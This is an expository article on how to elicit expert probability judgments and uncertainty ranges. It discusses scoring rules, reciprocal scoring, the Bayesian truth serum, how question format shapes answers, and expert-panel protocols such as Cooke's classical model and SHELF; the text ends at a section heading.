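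- For some outcome, a report $R_1$ gets a smaller penalty than a report $R_2$ although it gives that outcome a lower average probability, and the other outcome adds no more to the penalty of $R_1$ than to that of $R_2$.

In the second case, $R_1$ has a smaller penalty than $R_2$ whichever outcome occurs, so an expert should never report $R_2$, even if they believe it. This can happen when a penalty pushes models too hard towards flat distributions.

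The theorem's first case is too strong. The Brier score of the report's average probability, $(m_R-y)^2$, meets every condition listed, yet it is proper because no report has a better expected score than the honest one, although every report with the same average ties with it. Squared error is a similar counterexample to the version for numerical outcomes. An organiser can rely on a simpler result, that a score on a single yes/no outcome can be proper by ignoring the range but cannot reward an honest range over a dishonest one.

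Bengs and colleagues explain the difficulty by noting that an outcome can test a probability, but testing a distribution over probabilities would require observed probabilities, which nobody has. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) points out that the result does not cover some training methods, because they compare the model's second-order distribution directly with a target distribution. For human experts, the target distribution would have to come from other people.

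### Why ask for a range anyway

A range can show whether further research is worth its price. Suppose that strengthening the dam costs 600,000 euros and would prevent a loss of 10 million. At 5% the expected loss is 500,000, so an owner who minimises expected cost leaves the dam alone, whichever expert is advising. The expert who is sure of 5% expects to learn nothing from a test of the concrete. The other expects the test to show a chance of 0.1% or 9.9%, with both results equally likely. At 0.1% the owner would do nothing and face an expected loss of 10,000 euros, and at 9.9% the owner would strengthen the dam for 600,000. The average is 305,000, which is 195,000 less than the expected loss without the test, so on the second expert's view the test is worth up to 195,000 euros. If no test is possible and there is only one dam, the range should not change this owner's decision.

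The range also indicates how much new evidence should change an expert's estimate. In the table, ten dams without a failure lower the doubtful expert's estimate from 5% to 2.7% and leave the other expert's unchanged. An organiser who knows only the 5% estimate cannot tell how much the expert should revise it.

An organiser should pay only for the probability and treat the range as testimony, because experts can widen a range to look careful or narrow it to look authoritative without penalty. The organiser can still check the range in some ways. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) lists two requirements for second-order distributions: they should narrow as the sample grows, and shrink to a single point as it grows without limit. An expert whose range stays equally wide after a hundred relevant cases needs to explain why. Questions are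 also clearer when they name the evidence. For example, "What would you say if the concrete test failed?" is clearer than "how sure are you of your 5%?"

### When nobody is left to pay

Some questions take decades to resolve, which reduces the present value of any payment that depends on the outcome. At 5% interest, a promise of 1,000 euros in fifty years is worth about 87 euros today. Under a proper score, experts still do best in expectation by reporting honestly, but they have little reason to work hard on the answer.

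The incentive itself changes if the outcome affects whether the organiser pays. Let $s_1$ be the chance of payment if the event happens and $s_0$ the chance if it does not. An expert who believes $p$ and would receive a fixed sum minus a Brier penalty does best by reporting

$$\frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0}.$$

If a banking collapse would leave the organiser only a 50% chance of being able to pay, an expert who puts the probability of a collapse at 5% maximises their expected payment by reporting 2.6%. Human extinction makes $s_1$ zero, so the best report is zero for anyone who thinks survival is possible. This is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, because the expert is paid only if the disaster does not occur.

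Other questions never resolve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses how many deaths a national mask mandate would prevent. We can observe deaths with the mandate or without it, but not both. An organiser could ask for a forecast of deaths under each condition and score the one whose condition comes true, but comparing the two forecasts can mislead. A government is more likely to impose a mandate when deaths are high, so an expert who is convinced that masks save lives may honestly forecast more deaths with a mandate than without one. To isolate the mandate's effect, the question has to assume that the government acts immediately and everything else stays the same, and no outcome can settle that question.

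### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records on questions that did resolve.
2. The organiser divides them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
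4. The organiser pays more to those whose forecasts come closer to that median, usually measured by squared distance.

Results are available within days. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the Schelling point.

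Rewarding forecasters for matching one another can produce more than one *equilibrium*, a set of answers from which nobody gains by switching alone. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if all their answers match. They can answer 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. It is an equilibrium for all three to give any one of these answers. But if one of them always does the serious modelling and the other two know this, they can win only by matching her answer. This assumes that everyone who does the modelling arrives at the same figure.

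A more general model gives each forecaster two motives, a concern for the truth with weight α and a prize with weight π. With $\theta$ for the true answer and $\bar f$ for the others' average forecast, the best report is

$$f=\frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\theta]+\pi\,\mathbb{E}[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}.$$

If the other forecasters report unbiased estimates, a forecaster's best guess at their average is her own estimate of the truth, so she reports that. A bigger prize then also makes it worthwhile for her to do more research.

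The model depends heavily on the assumption that forecasters start with no shared view. Suppose a public model predicts 100,000 deaths, and each forecaster's own research gives an independent estimate that is just as reliable. One forecaster finds 200,000, so her own best estimate is 150,000. But she expects the others to stay close to the public figure. If forecasters give the prize nine times as much weight as the truth, in equilibrium each moves only one eleventh of the way from the public figure to their own finding, and she reports about 109,000.

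Karger and colleagues recognise that private information is a problem and recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. They also propose anonymous teams to deter collusion and separate prizes for good written reasoning to discourage laziness.

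### The experiments

The first study tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online gave five quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for ten quantities such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases at the end of the month. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that closeness to the real outcome would decide who won the prizes, and another that closeness to a panel of superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, would decide. The control group's prizes went to random winners. Lower scores are better:

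| Median score | Scored on outcome | Reciprocal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the 50% quantile | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Error of all five quantiles | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |

On the first measure, the two scored groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On the second, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03) but better than the control group.

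This is encouraging evidence for central estimates, with some limits. The reciprocal group was predicting a panel of known experts and was told that accuracy was the best way to win, so the study did not test ordinary people predicting each other. Failing to find a difference between the reciprocal and outcome groups also doesn't show that none exists. Based on the reported group means and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the reciprocal group's disadvantage on the first measure is about −0.07 to 0.19, which includes a disadvantage as large as the outcome group's whole advantage over the control group (0.18).

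The study provides much less evidence about spread and tails. Its second measure adds the squared distances between each of the five quantiles and the outcome. Forecasters get the best expected score on this measure by reporting their mean five times, so it favours narrow ranges whether or not they are justified. The pinball loss would have been a fair test. The group scored on outcomes gave narrower typical ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two, which may explain its advantage.

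In the second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 predicting US deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their median forecasts. The correlation was lower for the 75% quantile (0.74) and the 25% quantile (0.60).

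The question about deaths without any new policy did resolve. The combined panel's median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000 and the 95% quantile was 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two years of one pandemic are too little to judge calibration, but they show that teams can agree on policies while the panel badly underestimates deaths.

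Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%. Four participants gave the other team's possible bias as a reason, and three said they themselves might have information the other team lacked.

### Rewarding a shared error

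The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters for matching the other team's median, even when they have good reasons to disagree with it. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. Reporting 10% instead of 1% adds 0.0081 to her expected penalty. The ordinary Brier score gives her an equally strong incentive to report 10%, because reporting 1% would add the same amount.

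People can also be wrong about what others think. The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) describes markets in which participants bet on collective opinion. If they all misjudge that opinion, their bets will reflect the mistake, and the market's result may not match what anyone personally believes.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect a bias in others with equally strong records. This is plausible on familiar subjects but less so on existential risk, where a good record on elections or oil prices may not carry over and nobody has a record on the events themselves.

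Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a more modest case for reciprocal scores in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, calling them a silver standard. They would trust the scores only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict things that can be checked. They suggest pairing every question that will take years to resolve with a reciprocal question, which asks forecasters to predict other people's forecasts, so that they get quick feedback. They also suggest asking about early warning signs that resolve soon. An existential-risk tournament later used reciprocal questions.

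For small probabilities, reciprocal scoring has the practical advantage of not needing outcomes. The Brier score needs about 2,000 outcomes to tell a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. With reciprocal scoring, the organiser can see immediately which forecast is closer to the other team's median, and can measure distance on a logarithmic scale to penalise a tenfold gap heavily. The organiser can also score a range for that median with the pinball loss. However, the range would express uncertainty about the other team's answer, and that uncertainty may be small even when both teams know very little about the risk.

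### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a way to protect minority views. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each one. The score for an answer is

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share giving the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}},$$

where higher is better, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. An answer earns a high score by being more common than people predicted, even if few people give it.

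Suppose a large panel is asked, "Is the chance of this catastrophe above 5%?" Everyone initially thinks the share of the panel who privately believe "yes" is equally likely to be 30% or 10%. A panelist who believes "yes" treats her own view as evidence for the larger share and predicts that 25% of the panel believe "yes". A panelist who believes "no" predicts 19%. If everyone else is honest, the panelist who believes "yes" expects a score of 0.12 for answering "yes" and −0.07 for answering "no", so she should answer honestly even though she expects three quarters of the panel to disagree with her. The panelist who believes "no" should also answer honestly, because she expects 0.01 for "no" and −0.20 for "yes".

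The argument requires a large number of respondents who start from the same prior beliefs, update them correctly and expect each other to be honest. Ten specialists with rival theories of a risk do not fit that description well. Karger and colleagues cite 2017 work by Frank and co-authors in which the method improved honesty in online surveys.

The truth serum rewards forecasters only for honesty, so if nearly everyone on the panel sincerely believes that the chance is below 5%, it will record that belief even if it is wrong. Its advantage over reciprocal scoring is that the few who disagree have no reason to hide it, so the organiser can find them and ask for their evidence.

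## Experiments on how the question is put

The theorems assume that an expert has a distribution in mind and can read any number from it. If so, equivalent questions should get equivalent answers, and the organiser can choose between a tail probability and a quantile based only on incentives. Experimenters test this by asking comparable groups the same question in different formats, or by asking about quantities whose true values they can check.

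### Intervals that are too narrow

In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for the 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% quantiles of factual quantities that few people know exactly. The true value should have fallen outside the 1% to 99% range about 2% of the time, but it did so about 40% of the time. After the students saw their results, the rate on new questions was still about 20%. If the initial misses were split evenly between the two ends, the students' 99% quantiles were in effect 80% quantiles.

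Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), compared a single request for a range with separate requests for its lower and upper ends. People's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, and separate questions reduced the overconfidence. One explanation is that separate questions make people search for reasons the value might be low, and then for reasons it might be high. Separate questions are also better in scoring theory, because an organiser can reward two stated quantiles but not "any 90% range".

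A third format divides all possible values into bins and asks how likely each one is. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tested it in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010). Intervals computed from the bins were less overconfident than 90% intervals that people gave directly, and people who used the bins first later gave better intervals without them. Bins make people consider values they would otherwise ignore. But the organiser has to decide where the bins start and end, which hints at what values are reasonable.

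### Quantiles against bins

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the two formats with 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the value of the US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the bin format, people divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the quantile format, they gave the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

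Each person completed five forecasting surveys. The first and last contained the same questions with the formats swapped. The researchers wanted to know how reliably each format separates good forecasters from bad ones:

| | Bins | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of a person's accuracy across six questions (Cronbach's alpha; 1 is perfect) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Correlation between accuracy in the first and last surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
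| Variation in accuracy that scores on the other three surveys explain | 17% | 66% |

Simulations suggested a reason for the gap. Bin scores bunch together when the outcome lands where most people expect it. If it lands far away, only poor forecasters who happened to put extreme probabilities on the right bin can get a perfect score. Poor forecasters can therefore rank highest after a surprising outcome, which matters to an organiser choosing a panel for tail risks.

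Higher reliability doesn't show that the quantile forecasts were more accurate. The researchers scored the two formats differently, so the results can't be compared directly. Some people also misunderstood the quantile questions. Their five answers should have risen from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, but some people gave answers that fell, and others gave answers that rose and then fell like a bell curve. The abstract of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that errors and signs of confusion were more common with quantiles than with bins. This confusion may account for part of the reliability, since someone who misreads the question in every survey will score badly every time. An organiser can catch such mistakes by rejecting answers in the wrong order and showing the expert what each answer implies.

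Surveys about future dates involve a similar choice. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), some respondents gave the probability of an event by a fixed date and others gave a date for a fixed probability.

### Asking for quantiles without mentioning probability

People can give a quantile without knowing what one is. Someone who faces a heavy penalty for finishing a project late quotes a longer time than someone who faces a heavy penalty for finishing early. Eyting and Schmidt (2019) turned this into a method in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*. They asked for three estimates of the same quantity: one with underestimates penalized a third as much as overestimates, one with both penalized equally, and one with overestimates penalized a third as much as underestimates. Under the pinball loss, the best answers are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, respectively.

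They tested the method on 282 people in a Frankfurt laboratory. Half used it, and half gave probabilities for four bins of equal width. There were five tasks:

- the total of ten dice
- a random number from 0 to 99
- the number of dots on a screen
- the number on a ball drawn from an urn whose contents were partly unknown
- the highest temperature in Frankfurt on a past date

After answering once, each person received either weak or strong new information and answered again. This gave fifteen cases to compare: each task before new information, after weak information and after strong information.

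To check calibration, Eyting and Schmidt fitted a full distribution to each person's answers and calculated the probability of a value at or below the true one. For a calibrated group, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 0 or 1, the distributions are too narrow. The bins produced overconfident distributions in eight of the fifteen cases, while the point predictions did so in none. This may be because people rounded small probabilities in the outer bins down to zero.

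The point predictions gave distributions centred in the wrong place for the dots and the temperature, although strong information removed the error for the temperature. The bins, which told participants roughly where the answer lay by dividing the possible values into four equal parts, showed no such bias. By the CRPS, which averages the pinball loss over all quantiles, the two methods were about equally accurate at first except on the dots, where the bins did better. After new information, point predictions were at least as accurate as the bins on every task except the dots. They also took less time and predicted slightly better whether participants would pay a given price for an amount that depended on the outcome.

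For a new risk, an organiser has no reliable range from which to build the bins, so the bins may anchor forecasters to misleading values. Point predictions avoid that problem, but this experiment didn't test them in the tail. For the yearly loss used throughout, which is 0 in 90% of years, all three answers would be 0. Eyting and Schmidt suggest using more extreme levels, such as 90%, 99% and 99.9%, to approach a maximum. At 99.9%, people must imagine that underestimating is 999 times as bad as overestimating. People who can respond sensibly to a ratio of three may not be able to do so for a ratio of 999.

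### Very small probabilities

The format matters more as probabilities get smaller. Baruch Fischhoff and Don MacGregor showed this for causes of death in *Judged Lethality* (1983). Some people estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a disease would die from it. Others learned how many people had the disease and estimated the total number of deaths. For influenza, the typical estimate was about 390 deaths per 100,000 cases in the first format and the equivalent of about 6 in the second. Two further formats, which were about survivors, gave different figures again. But people ranked the dangers in much the same order in every format.

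The way people enter a percentage affects their answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked a representative Dutch sample for the chances of dying, catching flu and other health events. They randomly assigned people to type a number, click on a line from 0% to 100%, or click on a line with a magnifier for finer choices. Both lines led to fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. This is useful for rare events, because an answer of exactly 0% gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if the event happens.

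The largest reported format effect comes from a public survey run alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised both, surveyed 912 college graduates, whom Williams describes as largely from the UK and the US. The first survey asked for percentages. A follow-up with the same sample first showed ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning during one's lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked people to complete "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were:

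| By 2100 | Percentage | 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The answers in the first row differ between formats by a factor of 750,000, and those in the second by 600,000. As with the lethal diseases, the relative sizes barely changed. AI accounted for 40% of the total risk in one format and half in the other. These respondents may have had a view on how the two risks compare but no stable view on how large either one is.

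The survey cannot show what caused the drop, because the follow-up changed both the format and the examples. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers disagreed about which mattered more. One thought the odds format alone was enough, since people see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed two checks, one showing the same rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other keeping the odds but showing common examples, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll.

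There is some evidence for each view. The median answers lie just beyond the 1 in 10 million given for becoming president, which suggests that many people compared extinction with the examples and judged it less likely than the rarest one. But *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a risk as lower when it is stated as a percentage than as a frequency, such as 5 in every 100. Someone with a fixed sense of danger would then give a lower probability when using frequencies, though the effect would have to be extraordinarily strong to explain a factor of 750,000. The same paper notes that people sometimes mistake 1 in 700 for a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Anyone who made that mistake in the follow-up would have lowered their estimate while trying to raise it.

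Randomly assigning people to the four combinations of format and examples would separate the two causes. It would also remove any effect of order, since everyone answered in percentages first and may have thought more about the question by the second survey.

It is unknown whether experts would show the same effect. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most experts had already formed views on these risks and the superforecasters were more fluent in probability. The reader who thought the odds format was enough agreed that the effect would be smaller, but replied that a drop of three orders of magnitude among superforecasters and four among experts would still greatly change the tournament's estimates. The median estimate for extinction was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Both arguments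 are plausible, and only an experiment on experts can show how large the effect is.

Risks with known rates would make a good test. Suppose people gave 5% to each of 60 independent events whose true chance is about 1 in 15 million, and none happened. If 5% were right, the chance of that result would be under 5%, so it would cast serious doubt on the forecasts. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) described the Institute's plans for such work, which included checking whether top forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, testing their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chances, and asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Morris also describes how people often treat a very small chance as zero until someone asks about it, and then overestimate it, a difficulty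 that no question format removes.

One reader of that post, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then for a figure within it. The list of magnitudes could itself anchor the answers, so an organiser should try lists of different lengths. An easier precaution is to ask in both formats, show the expert any contradiction and record their final answer along with the original two.

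### Judging a variance directly

Few people can report a variance, even when they have all the information they need. Daniel Goldstein and Nassim Taleb tested people with financial training in *We Don't Quite Know What We Are Talking About When We Talk About Volatility* (2007). They described a stock whose daily moves follow a bell curve and average 1% in size, ignoring direction, and asked for the standard deviation. The correct answer is about 1.25%, because squaring gives large moves more weight. A common answer was 1%, the average size of a move, which understates the variance by 36%.

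The same confusion causes a much larger error when losses have a long tail. The yearly loss differs from its mean by 1.98 on average, but its standard deviation is 9.9. An expert who confused the two would imply a variance of 3.9 instead of 98.9. No payment scheme can correct this, because the expert would be honestly reporting the wrong quantity.

An organiser can instead ask for bins or quantiles and compute the variance, but the result then depends on how the organiser fills the gaps. In an example from Eyting and Schmidt, a person gives these chances for the change in their earnings over the next year: 10% for a fall of between 6% and 12%, 40% for a smaller fall, 30% for a rise of up to 6% and 20% for a rise of between 6% and 12%. The variance, in squared percentage points, could be any of these:

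| How the probability lies within each bin | Variance |
|---|---|
| As close to the overall mean as possible | 10.3 |
| All at the midpoint | 30.2 |
| Spread evenly | 33.2 |
| As far from the overall mean as possible | 68.0 |

The mean is 0.6% under both the midpoint and the even-spread assumptions. Eyting and Schmidt find the same pattern with other fitted curves, where the choice of curve hardly changes the centre but heavily affects the variance. The variance has no upper limit if the highest bin has none, which is usually the case for losses. Organisers who publish a variance computed this way should also publish the fitted curve, and preferably the result under a second curve.

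### Paying with a chance of a prize

The earlier calculations were for an expert who cares only about the average payment. An expert who dislikes risk may do better by misreporting. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 1% chance and will receive 1,000 euros minus 1,000 times the Brier penalty. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, their best report is about 3.6%. Exaggerating the probability lowers the payment only slightly if the event does not happen, and raises the payment if it does. If they believe the chance is 10%, their best report is 16.6%, so the distortion is proportionally larger for the smaller probability.

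The *binarised scoring rule*, which Schlag and van der Weele use for variances, removes this motive in theory by paying with a chance of a fixed prize. The expert wins if the score beats a random number. If $u$ is the expert's satisfaction from money and $P$ the chance of winning, their expected satisfaction is

$$u(0)+P\,[u(\text{prize})-u(0)] .$$

This is highest when $P$ is highest, whatever the shape of $u$, as long as the expert prefers the prize to nothing. An expert who believes the probability is 1% should therefore report 1%. Both groups in the Frankfurt experiment competed for prizes in this way.

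Evidence on whether people behave as the formula predicts is mixed. Eyting and Schmidt cite two studies from the 1990s, by Cox and Oaxaca and by Selten and co-authors, that found evidence against this. They also cite work from 2013 and 2015, by Harrison and co-authors and by Hossain and Okui, that found evidence for it.

David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson ran a more direct test in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). Their participants knew the objective chance of an event, so the researchers could see when a report was false. Explaining the incentives in detail increased false reports, and the errors tended towards the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the pairs of winning chances that the rule offers, without reporting a belief, most did not choose the theoretically best pair.

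Errors towards the middle are a particular problem for tail probabilities. Moving a belief of 50% to 54% changes it by less than a tenth, while moving 1% to 5% multiplies it by five. Under the rule, either move lowers the chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, which is worth 1.6 cents when the prize is 10 euros.

An organiser could hide the details and tell experts only that honesty gives them the best chance of winning. Eyting and Schmidt point out that this advice is debatable, because it is true only under assumptions about how people make decisions. This advice is still safer than a detailed explanation for getting honest reports, though experts who are used to checking contracts may ask for the formula.

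A small study of dairy farming in the Italian province of Trento suggests that the payment rule may matter less than theorists expect. In *Farmers and Other Experts’ Subjective Probability Distributions on Innovation-Related Methane Emission Reductions*, farmers, other experts and students spread 70 tokens over seven bins to show how much they thought a feed additive would cut methane emissions. Each person did this three times, under a different payment rule each time. One rule paid 25 euros only for an exact match with a distribution the researchers had built from the scientific literature. Another allowed a 10% margin in each bin, and the third used a quadratic score like the Brier score.

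There are about 219 million ways to place the tokens, so the exact-match rule offered almost no chance of a reward. Yet when the researchers compared each pair of rules in each bin, none of the 21 differences was significant at the 5% level. People may have answered sincerely under every rule, or they may have repeated their first answer. The second explanation has some support, because answers differed significantly in three of the seven bins between people who started with the exact-match rule and people who started with the quadratic score. An organiser who wants to learn how a payment rule affects answers should therefore assign different experts to different rules and include some questions with known probabilities.

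## Expert panels tested on questions with known answers

Organisations that need numbers for a decision often convene a panel of specialists and follow a written protocol. Three common protocols are Cooke's classical model, the Sheffield framework (SHELF) and IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In all three, experts first answer privately. Cooke's model then weights the experts by their scores on seed questions, which have known answers. In SHELF, the experts discuss their answers and agree on one distribution. In IDEA, they discuss their answers and revise them privately, and the organiser then averages the revised answers.

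### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed the classical model in the 1980s. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe these steps:

1. The organiser writes the questions of interest and a set of seed questions from the same field.
2. Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every question.
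3. The organiser scores each expert's calibration on the seed questions.
4. The organiser scores how informative each expert's answers are.
5. The product of the two scores is the expert's weight, except that experts with calibration below a cutoff get a weight of zero.
6. The organiser averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

The best seed questions are forecasts that resolve soon. If a panel must forecast the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, the organiser can ask in November about recent figures due in an official report in December.

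The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins, to which the expert gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organiser counts how many true answers fall in each bin. With $M$ seed questions, a share $s_k$ of answers in bin $k$ and an expected share $p_k$, the test statistic is

$$2M\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The calibration score is a p-value, the chance that an expert with correct quantiles would get a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The standard method approximates that chance using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

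Suppose the counts on ten seed questions are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Each outer bin adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.538 to the sum, and each inner bin adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.162. The total is 0.751, and multiplying by 20 gives 15.0. The last column of the table comes from adding up the probabilities of all possible counts instead of using the approximation:

| Counts in the four bins | Statistic | Calibration score | Exact p-value |
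|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 0.0015 |

The test clearly identifies the expert who missed six answers out of ten, but small differences between good scores mean little. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical ranges, but one gets four medians exactly right. The expert with the exact medians scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true answer equal to the median counts in the lower bin. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) proposes a different test, based on a version of the CRPS, with an exact distribution.

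The information score compares the expert's distribution with a uniform distribution over a range that covers the whole panel's answers, plus 10% at each end. If $p_k$ is the probability the expert gives to bin $k$ and $r_k$ is that bin's share of the range, the score is $\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/r_k)$. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, and quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. But quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although they span three times the width of the first set, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

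Ten seed questions provide almost no information about how well an expert judges a 1% tail. If an expert's 99% quantile is correct, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten answers exceeds it. If it is actually a 95% quantile, that chance is still 60%. The organiser would need about 300 independent questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer above a correct 99% quantile. In the usual version of the model, experts don't give a 99% quantile, and an answer just above their 95% quantile is treated the same as one a thousand times larger.

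### Does the score reward honesty on each question?

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest about each variable. Cooke's proof covers only an expert's long-run average over many questions. With ten questions, an expert could place one range absurdly high and another absurdly low, and make the other eight wide enough to be sure of containing the answer. If the medians of those eight are honest, the expected calibration score is about 0.63. An honest, perfectly calibrated expert expects only about 0.44, because chance often produces too many or too few misses. The wide ranges lower the information score, so the trick may not raise the expert's weight, but the calibration score alone does not prevent it.

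Adding up the pinball losses on all questions would reward honesty on each one. Colson and Cooke (2017) object in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that seed questions often have different units, and ask how to add an error in bacterial colonies to one in micrograms of nitrogen per litre. An organiser could divide each loss by a scale fixed in advance, but the choice of scales would affect the ranking.

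In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replies to Clemen with an example in which a proper score ranks a badly calibrated expert first. Two experts forecast rain on 1,000 days, and each uses the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% for 100 days apiece. It rains exactly as often as the first expert says. For the second expert, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on the rest. The second expert's quadratic score is higher, and therefore better, at 0.835 against 0.665.

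Cooke concludes that rewarding individual forecasts and rewarding calibration are different goals. But for yes/no decisions, the second expert deserves the better score, because someone who takes a precaution whenever the forecast exceeds the precaution's cost ratio $c$ loses less by following the second expert at every $c$ between 5% and 95%. Calibration matters more when the probabilities go straight into a risk model and can't be corrected first.

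### SHELF and IDEA

Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed SHELF at the University of Sheffield. A typical session goes like this:

1. The organiser gives everyone the same summary of the evidence and trains them in making probability judgments.
2. Each expert privately states plausible limits, a median and usually quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles).
3. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group.
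4. The experts explain their differences.
5. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator fits a curve to the agreed answers and reads back what it implies, so that the group can correct it.

The last step is useful for tails, because the facilitator can tell the group that its curve gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding a threshold and ask whether that seems right. But discussion lets a confident speaker pull the group towards one view. Hanea and Nane list dominating personalities and halo effects among the drawbacks of bringing experts together. SHELF also doesn't require seed questions, so there is usually no record of how accurate the experts in a session were.

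IDEA, which researchers have since applied to AI-enabled cyber risk, keeps the discussion but does not require agreement. The experts investigate the question and answer privately, discuss everyone's anonymised answers, and then give a second private estimate, which the organiser aggregates, often with equal weights. For a quantity, the question has four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
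2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested this format on epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). After they converted the answers to 80% ranges, 68% of the ranges contained the true value. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than those in earlier studies that fixed the confidence level in advance.

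The conversion can itself make ranges too narrow. The usual method stretches each side of the range in proportion to the confidence level. If an expert gives a low estimate of 5, a high estimate of 15 and a best estimate of 10 with 60% confidence, the method multiplies each side by 90/60 = 1.5 to get a 90% range of 2.5 to 17.5. If the expert's beliefs follow a normal distribution, that range holds only 79% of the probability, and the correct 90% range is about 0.2 to 19.8. Fatter tails would require a wider range. The organiser also has to assume how the probability outside the range is split between the two ends, so the upper limit is not a known quantile.

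An organiser can reward experts for honestly stating how confident they are that a range contains the true value, because the range either contains it or doesn't. Rewarding a good choice of range is harder. Under the Brier score, an expert who gives an enormous range with 100% confidence is not penalised.

### How well calibrated panel members have been

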